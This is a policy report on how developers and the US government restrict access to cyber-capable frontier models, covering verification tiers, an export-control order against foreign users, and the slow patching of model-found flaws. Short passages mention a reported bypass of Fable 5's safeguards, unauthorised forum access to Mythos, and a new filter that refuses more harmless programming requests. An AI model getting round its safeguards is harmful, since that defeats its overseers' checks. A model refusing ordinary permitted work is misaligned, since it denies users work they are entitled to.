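1. The applicant takes out an eligible paid plan and opens a checklist on OpenAI's website.
2. They register at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. OpenAI then disables sign-in by password, email code or text message.
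3. They store recovery keys and sign in again. Someone who loses both the sign-in devices and the recovery keys may lose the account for good.
4. They verify their identity. Applicants must be at least 18.
5. They choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. OpenAI reviews the request. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

Approval does not change anything until the user switches Daybreak on. Without that, OpenAI's standard safeguards apply.

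Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a patch works. Red adds authorised attacks, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. Only organisations can get Red, and they go through stronger verification. Red includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval, and organisations that connect their own software to it must send requests from approved network addresses.

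The two companies' tiers cover similar tasks but offer different models. Anthropic gives approved individuals its strongest model, with some cyber safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's Blue users get fewer refusals only from less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the UK's Zero Energy range in every run, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. An independent researcher can therefore get closer to the frontier for security work through Anthropic, although OpenAI had the more open policy in April.

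Neither company sells access outright. OpenAI states that a purchase or commercial contract alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and it bars customers from passing access on to third parties.

### The case for holding a model back

Anthropic argues that giving defenders Mythos first lets them fix some of the flaws it can find in existing software before attackers have an equivalent tool. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

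The forecast has proved broadly right, though at least one developer took less time than predicted. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, and Moonshot published its weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If the head start ended with that release, it lasted about seven months for the first Glasswing partners, five for the June group, and one for a security team that applied when the programme opened in October. The head start may continue in exploit development, which AISI's comparison did not test.

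The best reason to give access first to companies that make widely used software is that their repairs also protect organizations without access. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, millions of machines get the fix through an ordinary update, including computers at a clinic in another country. With its own access, the clinic would find the same flaw but still have to wait for Mozilla to fix it.

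The value of that time depends on how fast people can make repairs. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of these serious reports and confirmed over 90 per cent of those they checked, but roughly 4,450 had not been reviewed. Anthropic says that checking and patching are now the bottleneck.

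That backlog is a reason to coordinate scans of shared open-source code. Volunteers can't keep up with the reports they have, and a thousand more organisations scanning the same code would mostly add to the backlog. A defender of restricted release could cite this as a reason to limit access, but an electricity company that scans its own software adds nothing to the volunteers' workload and has its own staff to make the repairs.

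Anthropic did not present limiting access to a small group as a lasting solution either. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The expansion of access in October was a large step towards that, but those who gained access then had already missed part of the head start.

### Objections to the developer as gatekeeper

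People the developer didn't choose may still get into a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day the model was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. The group had access for two weeks while CISA had none. The report doesn't indicate that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Restriction still kept the model to far fewer people than a public release would have, but a hand-picked list doesn't guarantee that only the people on it are using the model.

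The complaint about unpublished criteria was fair in April. Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted, but gave outsiders no test for judging whether they qualified and no general way to apply, though it did invite open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme. OpenAI said in its own announcement that its mechanisms "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an academic who helped Meta design its Oversight Board, interprets that line as a criticism of Glasswing.

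Anthropic now publishes what each tier requires and what evidence it accepts, but the published grounds for refusal leave it a great deal of discretion. An applicant can learn that its country's legal environment matters, but not which countries pass or how Anthropic weighs the risk that access will be diverted against the importance of a water supply.

Neither company offers an independent appeal. An organisation that Anthropic turns down may reapply to Anthropic after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also says Daybreak is not available in every region.

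OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It admitted that the error was its own and apologised, but the users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A public body that built its incident response around such access would need a way to restore it the same day.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the problem of a company that both sells a model and decides who may use it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security firms want the strongest models for the products they sell. The developers profit from this demand and were considering stock market listings at the time. Some of the first partners also had commercial ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview through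 their cloud platforms, and Amazon and Google are large investors in the company.

These ties are evidence of a conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic admitted or refused anyone for commercial reasons. All three companies would belong on almost any list of firms whose software the world depends on. But because the reasons for each decision are private, a competitor of CrowdStrike that was refused access can't tell whether it was refused for security reasons. The essay on Glasswing warns that a badly designed version of the project could become a cartel, in which rivals have to beg established companies for permission. It recommends an independent institution with its own board and funding. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. As of December, the company still handles admissions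 itself, together with the US government at the top tier.

Critics also objected to the choice of large firms. Gottheimer pointed out in his letter that a list of about forty companies excluded many vulnerable organisations of every size. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, argued that workers and watchdogs needed to be included alongside the handpicked group. Repairing common software benefits everyone, which answers part of this objection. But those repairs don't fix a small bank's own code or a hospital's badly configured network, which no large software company will scan.

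### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

On 8 October Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for organisations of that kind. It combines Anthropic's models, engineers and threat research with the experience of outside firms. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists eleven of these firms, including general consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, industrial security specialists such as Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and two makers of industrial equipment, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The list also includes CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both original Glasswing partners.

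The mix makes sense because industrial equipment often runs for decades, and an operator can't restart a water plant whenever a patch arrives. A model may find a flaw, but somebody who knows the plant has to decide whether and when to fix it. Anthropic concedes that AI can't solve many of the difficulties of defending infrastructure.

The programme is for providers of critical infrastructure, but eligibility is only loosely defined, and Anthropic is starting with "a small cohort of providers" to learn what works. It has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators, to help them scan and patch code, respond to incidents and test defences. Operators outside the first cohort can still apply for Defense Access in the ordinary way, but that route provides a model without the engineers.

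Smaller American public bodies can also apply for up to $100,000 each in credits from Anthropic, which has set aside up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Towns in countries such as Portugal or Kenya may have the same problems and less money, but they are not eligible.

The October announcement also included a free scanning service for open-source projects. A project that signs up gets periodic reports with a demonstration of each flaw and possible patches. Anthropic sends the reports before a person has reviewed them, as some maintainers had asked, so they arrive sooner but contain more mistakes.

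### The dispute with the US Defense Department

A developer's conditions can also restrict its own government. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes of frontier AI for national security. They then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

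Anthropic did not give in, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In June the US government was among the organisations with access to Mythos, and it now helps review applicants for the top tier.

In this dispute, one of the largest buyers in the world could not negotiate two clauses out of the developer's terms, but it could exclude the developer from work done by the buyer and its contractors. A health ministry or a small country's cyber agency has no comparable threat to make, so it will usually have to accept the developer's terms or do without the model.

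Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because it had relied on two legal designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

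On 25 September, by contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling leaves the department with a legal basis for its restrictions, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes it as a victory for the Pentagon and President Trump. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

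## How a home government can cut off foreign users

The US government can cut off foreign users of an American model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later but reserved the right to reinstate it. Export control law developed around goods and technical information that one party transfers to another, and many lawyers doubt that it covers the use of a model over the internet.

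### The letter and the law behind it

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes a rule that binds every exporter. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence.

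Such a letter works fast because few people have to agree to it. BIS can skip the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The June letter went out without their review, according to S&P Global (2026).

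Under the US deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If a firm in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, that counts as an export to India. The term "foreign person" covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, as well as companies incorporated elsewhere.

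This rule covers the users of an AI model only if the model is controlled technology and letting somebody use it counts as releasing it. The second condition is harder to show. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat the remote use of cloud software as no export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its supporters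 thought BIS lacked that power.

The government could reply that use amounts to release because a rival could copy the model's abilities through distillation. But US law lets companies give foreign nationals in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also treat some answers as controlled technology themselves, such as instructions that help someone build an attack tool. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable, but a ban on dangerous answers would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not block those answers.

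Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, calls the legal framework plausible. The objections look stronger for ordinary users, because those objections rest largely on the department's own earlier statements. The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

### From the order to its withdrawal

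Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that government officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). The ban covered foreign staff at American companies, including Anthropic's own, and cyber defenders in partner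 countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

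Pressure on the department grew over the next two weeks. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Among other things, they asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

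On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. More than 100 American companies and institutions could get the model back, according to a source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The ban still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's partners in other countries.

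The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own list of promises is longer. The company will give government testers earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also quickly tell officials about serious ways round its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had already trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more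 harmless programming requests than before.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The end of the order did not restore foreign users' access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which international partners could have the model. ENISA, for example, waited until September for access.

### What was new compared with chips and weights

Until June 2026, export controls on AI mostly concerned hardware. BIS had used private letters to stop chip sales to particular customers or countries. The June order used the same kind of letter for a service and covered every foreigner.

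| | Chip controls | AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models, as well as chips | Two named models, including remote use |
| Which foreigners | Companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever their offices are | Recipients of the weights, with an exception for exports by companies from the US and some allied countries | All foreign persons, including those in the US |
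| Form | Published rules, and letters to single companies | Published rule | Letter to one company |

The chip column reflects guidance of 31 May, summarised in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The order came less than two weeks later. A Canadian company could thus buy American chips more easily than it could use Fable 5.

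The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule was meant to control how advanced chips and models spread around the world. Its model controls covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists exemptions for open-weight models and for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The rule would have affected developers that wanted to put copies of their models on servers abroad, but not ordinary foreign users, who never receive the weights.

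In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and declined to enforce it in the meantime. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a restriction that affected far more people, a contrast that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls remarkable. The older rule was complicated, but foreign customers could read it and work out how it applied to them.

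The legal grounds were also unusual. Lutnick relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had never used, according to an expert cited by Dawn. He also relied on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers such a risk credible, given the models' capabilities, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person regardless of country.

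### The US executive order and memorandum of June 2026

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary way to do some of the same things. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. The order gave three agencies 60 days to build a classified test of cyber ability and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Because the test is classified, a foreign customer can't tell in advance which models will be covered. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

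A presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 followed on 5 June. It directs the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Fudan University quotes the memorandum as also requiring contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The US government made this demand for uninterrupted access one week before it cut off its allies' access.

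The June letter appears to have put pressure on developers to join the voluntary scheme. When asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer advises companies that, for the same reason, staying out of the scheme carries a significant risk.

OpenAI went along with a similar request from the administration, announcing on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved these partners, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The company presented this as a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process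 that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released the model more widely in July. It therefore accepted, for a few weeks, that the government would have a say in which customers of any nationality got one model first, which is much less than agreeing that officials may routinely approve its foreign customers.

Anthropic has gone further by letting the US government help review applications for the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. This affects far fewer people than the June order did, but it lets the government take part in decisions about individual foreign users without imposing a licence requirement, which would raise legal doubts.

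There were still no public standards when Kessler testified. According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, he described the June controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. At the same hearing, he said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

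### The security case and the experts' letter

The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models. That fear has some basis, since Mythos-class models can take over simulated company networks in tests. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials sent the letter only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

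The specific evidence was weaker than the general fear implied. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but some of the officials involved apparently came to a similar view. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that they later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

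*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to export controls. A government can restrict only models that would let an adversary do more than it already could with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. The AI Diffusion rule leaned towards the narrower approach by exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones. By that standard, the Amazon report gave little reason to ban Fable 5. The broader approach could justify the ban, but it would equally justify banning GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

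Hoefer's best argument for the broader approach is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This is convincing for weights, which anyone can copy, but less convincing for a closed model, which the developer can switch off within hours, as Anthropic demonstrated. Delay would still do some harm, because an attacker would keep any exploits made in the meantime and a rival would keep any answers collected for distillation. That harm is much smaller than the harm from a leaked model.

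The ban on Mythos 5 is harder to explain. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's cyber filters, which did not apply to approved users of Mythos 5. The government may have been responding to a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that this report had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the matter with the company.

Within two days, on 14 June, more than 80 executives and security specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. More than 100 people had signed within a week, including experts from allied countries, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Critics argued that the order weakened the common defence because attackers could use other tools while defenders lost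 one of their best. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that the government had "scored an own goal against us".

Some signatories had a stake in the outcome, including Nvidia, one of the first Glasswing partners. Their main point still holds, at least for Mythos 5, because its users were mostly organisations that Anthropic had picked to repair important software. The government readmitted more than 100 of them first, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, which suggests that officials came to agree.

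### A shared security problem or a weapon against Europe

Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch". The French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, and a European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, considers this a misreading. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, Americans included. When that failed, officials needed a legal tool they could use at once, and he finds none that would clearly have let them stop Americans from using an American model. Emergency economic powers, for example, require a threat that comes largely from abroad. Export control was available, but it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. On this reading, the order's wording followed from the law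 and is weak evidence of the government's aims. In practice, American users lost the models along with everyone else.

He still criticizes that line because nationality is a poor guide to dangerous use. The order shut out a French specialist defending a hospital but not an American criminal.

Christakis is probably right about the original aim, since a government that wanted to disadvantage Europe would hardly have begun by asking for the models to go offline at home. But the exemption of 26 June did favour the American side, because it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's partners in allied countries could not. This need not reflect hostility towards Europe, as officials could vet American organisations more easily and had more reason to care about them. Even so, the effect on a European grid operator was the same as if the delay had been deliberate.

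### Whether frontier models are a chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that many global networks run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can cut rivals off, using the hub as a chokepoint, or gather information by watching what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Iranian banks lost access to it in 2012 under European law and American pressure, and had no comparable network to use instead.

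Closed frontier models fit part of this description. A few companies under US jurisdiction control the strongest ones, and every request passes through servers that the developer controls or authorises. A single letter stopped the service worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the producer state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances.

The comparison is weaker in three respects. First, a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a security team can switch to another model on its own. In June it could have turned to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older models, though with weaker results. Second, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control key points in the chip supply chain that American developers depend on, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains. A lasting cut-off would give these countries a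 reason to retaliate. Third, a chokepoint is most useful to a state that can choose whom to cut off, which the US government could not do in June because Anthropic had no means of telling foreigners from Americans.

That last obstacle is getting smaller. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic updated its privacy policy after the order to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. Together with the identity checks in its Cyber Verification Program, this data would make it easier for the company to obey a future order to cut off foreign users but not Americans.

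The panopticon effect has become more relevant too, because Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic for its strongest models and has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. The promise does not give officials a general right to read foreign customers' requests, but a foreign ministry or cyber agency would still want to know how Anthropic decides what counts as malicious.

Frontier models are therefore a chokepoint for users who need the best cyber ability available at a given moment, such as a team trying to find flaws before attackers do. The American government has much less leverage over most other work, and over anyone who can wait some months.

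### What the encryption controls of the 1990s suggest

The United States has tried to limit foreign access to powerful software before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, while Americans could use the same products freely. In 2000 the government dropped most of the licensing requirements for commercial products.

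In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, argues that when American controls are too strict, foreign buyers turn to other suppliers and other countries develop substitutes. His examples include encryption, night-vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors. The substitutes may be worse at first, but sales pay for improvement, and American companies lose revenue they need for their next products. Investors saw the same danger in June, when a Deutsche Bank strategist warned that a lasting restriction would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

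The comparison with encryption is imperfect because foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics, and anyone with a copy of a program could pass it on. Users of Mythos 5 don't have a copy of the model, and few companies can afford to train a substitute. A control on one closed model can therefore last as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and the government is willing to accept the drawbacks.

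A control on what the model can do is much less durable. If the June order had stayed in force, foreign defenders and attackers could have had comparable help with testing or attacking networks before the end of the year from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the US government cannot switch off with a letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The evidence supports them on this timescale. A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders use it to make repairs, but the order took away one of their best tools for doing so.

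Reinsch does not conclude that governments should leave exports alone, because leaked technology does more harm now that the United States faces a capable competitor such as China. He sees no clearly right level of control and would rather the United States focus on staying ahead.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain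 freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The Chinese draft thus does not restrict the remote use that the American order prohibited. It is closer to the AI Diffusion rule, because it controls the movement of the technology rather than the use of a service. But the Diffusion rule exempted open weights, whereas under the Chinese draft's simplified licensing, a developer still needs a licence.

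That difference matters to countries that see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against another American order. They can keep running versions they have already downloaded, and the exemption for public technology protects those releases. Future releases are less certain, since the Chinese government could delay or refuse a licence for the next strong model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

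## How exclusion affects infrastructure in other countries

An infrastructure operator that can't use a restricted model still benefits when others use it. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in widely used software and the developers repair it, operators everywhere can install the patch. But no partner will examine the excluded operator's own code or network settings, and old control equipment may go unpatched for years. Patches for shared software also arrive slowly, because people can't check and repair flaws nearly as fast as the models find them.

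### From discovery to an installed patch

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that secures connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and then put up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's developers have since patched it, according to Anthropic. A flaw like this goes through five stages before a device in another country is safe:

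1. The model produces a candidate, which may be a program crash or only a hypothesis about a weakness.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this check for some findings.
3. The maintainers receive the report in private. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before it publishes the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
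4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Operators install it. If the flawed code is part of a larger product, such as a router or a hospital scanner, the manufacturer first has to build the patch into an update of its own.

An operator without access to Mythos has no part in the first four stages, but it can install the same patch as everyone else. The flaws Anthropic has published so far include one in DHIS2, a health information system that health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use, and others in open62541, a library that helps industrial machines exchange data.

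A country without access to the most capable models still needs to install software patches. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists WannaCry among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck in May 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Models that make this comparison quickly leave less time to install the patch before an attack.

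If only one operator uses a piece of software, nobody outside that operator will patch it. Anthropic scans open-source code, but under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* it examines closed code only with authorisation. For example, flaws in a billing system that a contractor wrote for a single water company stay hidden until the company scans the code or invites someone else to.

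Operators of industrial control systems can rarely stop them to install a patch, so even known flaws can stay open for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Access to a strong model might therefore give a power company a longer list of flaws that it can't repair soon. The company could still use the list to find its most vulnerable machines and cut them off from the rest of its network.

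Configuration mistakes are also specific to each network. Two companies can run the same fully patched software, and one may still be easy to break into because its firewall lets office computers reach the pumps. Finding such a mistake requires testing the actual network, and the strongest closed models have become very good at finding ways through networks. An operator without access to them has to rely on human testers and weaker models.

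### How many of the flaws people have repaired

The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had repaired. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Firefox is still the best-documented case. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that all 271 repairs went out in a single release. An earlier scan of Firefox with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes.

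In September the security researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, not the partners' 10,000 flaws, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The scan had produced 26,153 candidates, and he calculated that about 10 per cent had been disclosed and under 1 per cent fixed. Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched, or 1.6 per cent, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts of fixes.

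Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

By November, maintainers had patched about 200 more flaws than they had by late August, but the share of candidates patched hardly changed because the number of candidates also grew. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had recorded 97 patches by 22 May. Between then and November, maintainers released a little over three patches per day, while Anthropic's models added about ninety candidates.

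The share understates how well repair is going, because nobody has checked most of the candidates and some will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it. Even so, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The list counts a patch once maintainers release it, but operators may not have installed it.

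Checking the findings takes skilled people, and Anthropic calls it the slowest step. The outside firms confirmed that 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, but only one was a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was a harmless bug.

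The model's severity ratings do not help much in deciding what to fix first, because they tend to be higher than the maintainers'. In Garrity's September count of findings rated by both the model and maintainers, maintainers judged only 51.3 per cent to be high or critical. Delay also creates extra work. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The European Commission plans to match important projects with sponsors who can lend staff or tools. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

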